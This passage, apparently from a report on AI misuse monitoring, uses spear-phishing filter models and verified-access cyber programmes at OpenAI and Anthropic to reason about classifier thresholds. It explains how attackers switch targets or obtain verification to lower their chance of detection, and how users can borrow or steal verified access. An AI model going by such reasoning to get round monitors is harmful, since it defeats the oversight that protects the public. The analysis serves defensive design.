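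Each user u of an organisation gets a separate filtering threshold, which determines the miss rate f_u, the share of malicious emails that reach that user. L_u is the expected damage if every targeted email gets through. It combines how often attacks occur, how likely the user is to fall for one and how much harm would follow. The attacker can target only a limited number of users, because many similar emails would attract attention, and picks those with the highest f_u × L_u. The organisation's expected loss is

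Σ over targeted users of f_u × L_u + Σ over all users of [f_u × N_u + FP(f_u) × C_u]

N_u is the damage from ordinary malicious email, such as spam, and C_u is the loss from blocking harmless email. FP(f_u) is the false-alarm rate at the chosen miss rate.

At the best thresholds, the miss rate f_u times L_u equals the same level, Λ, for every user in a middle range. If Λ is 0.2, an accountant with an L of 4 gets a miss rate of 5%, and a receptionist with an L of 1 gets 20%. Some users are so valuable that their product stays above Λ even with the filter that would be best for a known target. For others, the product stays below Λ with an ordinary filter because they aren't worth attacking.

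In the middle range, the organisation filters some targeted users less strictly than it would if the attacker couldn't switch targets, because stricter filters would send the attacker to another user. The organisation can find the best thresholds by searching over the single number Λ, which makes the method practical for many users.

Laszka and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers trained on two public email collections and 31 simulated users. They compared it with two uniform thresholds, one chosen for an attacker who picks targets at random and one for an attacker who picks the users with the highest L. The strategic thresholds gave lower expected losses in every test, and the advantage didn't shrink as the attacker targeted more users.

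The result supports personal thresholds more clearly than strategic ones. Both alternatives gave everyone the same threshold, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of anticipating the attacker from the benefit of allowing for differences between users. The model also gives every user the same trade-off between misses and false alarms, although a monitor may be much less accurate in one group, as Case B shows. Finally, the organisation has to know the damage figures, and an AI company would find it hard to quantify the harm from one leaked answer about pathogens.

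Later work relaxed other assumptions. Zhao and colleagues, in *Optimizing Personalized Email Filtering Thresholds to Mitigate Sequential Spear Phishing Attacks*, considered attackers who plan a series of attempts, and their thresholds served the defender better than two existing methods did. Laszka, Lou and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Multi-Defender Strategic Filtering Against Spear-Phishing Attacks*, studied many self-interested defenders who each set a threshold. When the defenders and the attacker all choose at once, a stable outcome always exists and is the best one for the defenders as a group, even though each defender might be expected to filter too strictly to push attackers onto the others. If the defenders commit first, there may be no stable outcome. AI companies are in a similar position, because a user blocked by one company's monitor can try another company's model.

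### Contexts that are expensive to fake

An operator can also make it harder for users to switch contexts by requiring proof. Anyone can claim in a prompt to be a nurse or a security tester, so anyone can get a threshold that depends on such a claim. A passport or a company's testing accreditation is much harder to fake.

Verification suits cybersecurity because the text of a request often doesn't show its purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone fixing software or someone planning to attack it, so no threshold on the text alone can separate the two.

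OpenAI launched its programme in February 2026 and, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), expanded it in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Safeguards restrict approved users less on work that could serve attack or defence, and users in the highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models do towards verifying who uses them.

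By August, Daybreak had two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* explains that Daybreak Blue removes the system-level safeguards that screen cybersecurity requests. This is like raising the blocking threshold until no request reaches it. Daybreak Red adds a model that refuses less, because the general model still refused some requests after OpenAI removed the screening. The Next Web lists the conditions for access as identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations. The newest model of this kind, GPT-6 Cyber, is also restricted to authorised security researchers, as Abdullahi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber*.

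OpenAI has a similar arrangement for biology. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, it announced wider access to its biology model, GPT-Rosalind, for vetted developers and US government partners.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's general models block most cybersecurity work by design. The programme offers "reduced blocking classifiers", which could mean higher thresholds, fewer blocked topics or both. Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), describes three tiers.

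| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, after a review involving the US government | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | 25 |

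Higher tiers require more evidence from applicants. An individual who wants Defense Access must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs proof such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued vulnerability. Every tier still prohibits some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks.

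Other rules make it harder for approved users to pass on their access. OpenAI forbids them from reselling access or building it into products for customers. Anthropic requires separate approval for client work and makes organisations replace their access keys at least once every seven days. Without such rules, an attacker could borrow or steal a verified identity instead of faking one.

### How far identity can move the threshold

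Verification changes the odds of harm, so the cost rule described earlier can use it. For hard requests in case A, with one harmful message for every 800 harmless ones, setting the alarm at a 0.5% probability of harm gave a threshold of 2.96. Suppose verified users send one harmful message for every 8,000 harmless ones. Their threshold rises to 3.73, and the false-alarm rate on their hard requests falls from 2.5% to 0.3%. The monitor would also detect fewer of their harmful requests, 61% instead of 85%.

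This threshold is correct only while verification keeps attackers out. If harm became as common among verified users as among everyone else, the correct threshold would go back to 2.96. An operator who measured the odds of harm only once, before attackers had any reason to apply for verification, would set the threshold too high.

In this example, passing verification raises an attacker's chance of going undetected from 15% to 39%. The requirement deters people for whom those 24 percentage points are worth less than the trouble and the risk of exposure, so it will deter casual misusers better than a well-funded group that expects to gain a lot from a successful attack. Anthropic considers the risk that someone could divert or compel access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

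Both companies also try to keep the ability to review what verified users did. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data so that it can detect misuse. OpenAI warns that it may limit the use of its more permissive models where it can't see how customers use them. A lenient threshold is less risky if the operator can find abuse later and withdraw access, although that doesn't undo an attack that has already succeeded.

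The benefit to harmless users is plausible but hard to measure. Van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, describes how Claude Opus 5.5 stopped partway through a coding session and a weaker model took over. The notice said the safeguards can flag work unrelated to cybersecurity. Van de Meer, who writes a blog on IT security, applied for verification the same day. He adds that the checks also cover files and search results the model reads, so text the user never wrote can trigger an interruption. Verification reduces such interruptions, but Anthropic acknowledges that approved users may still find allowed work blocked.

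Neither company's help page for its programme gives false-alarm rates for verified and unverified users, or the number of verified accounts that turned out to be abusive. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one verified request in 8,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to examine about 24,000 randomly chosen requests and find no misuse.
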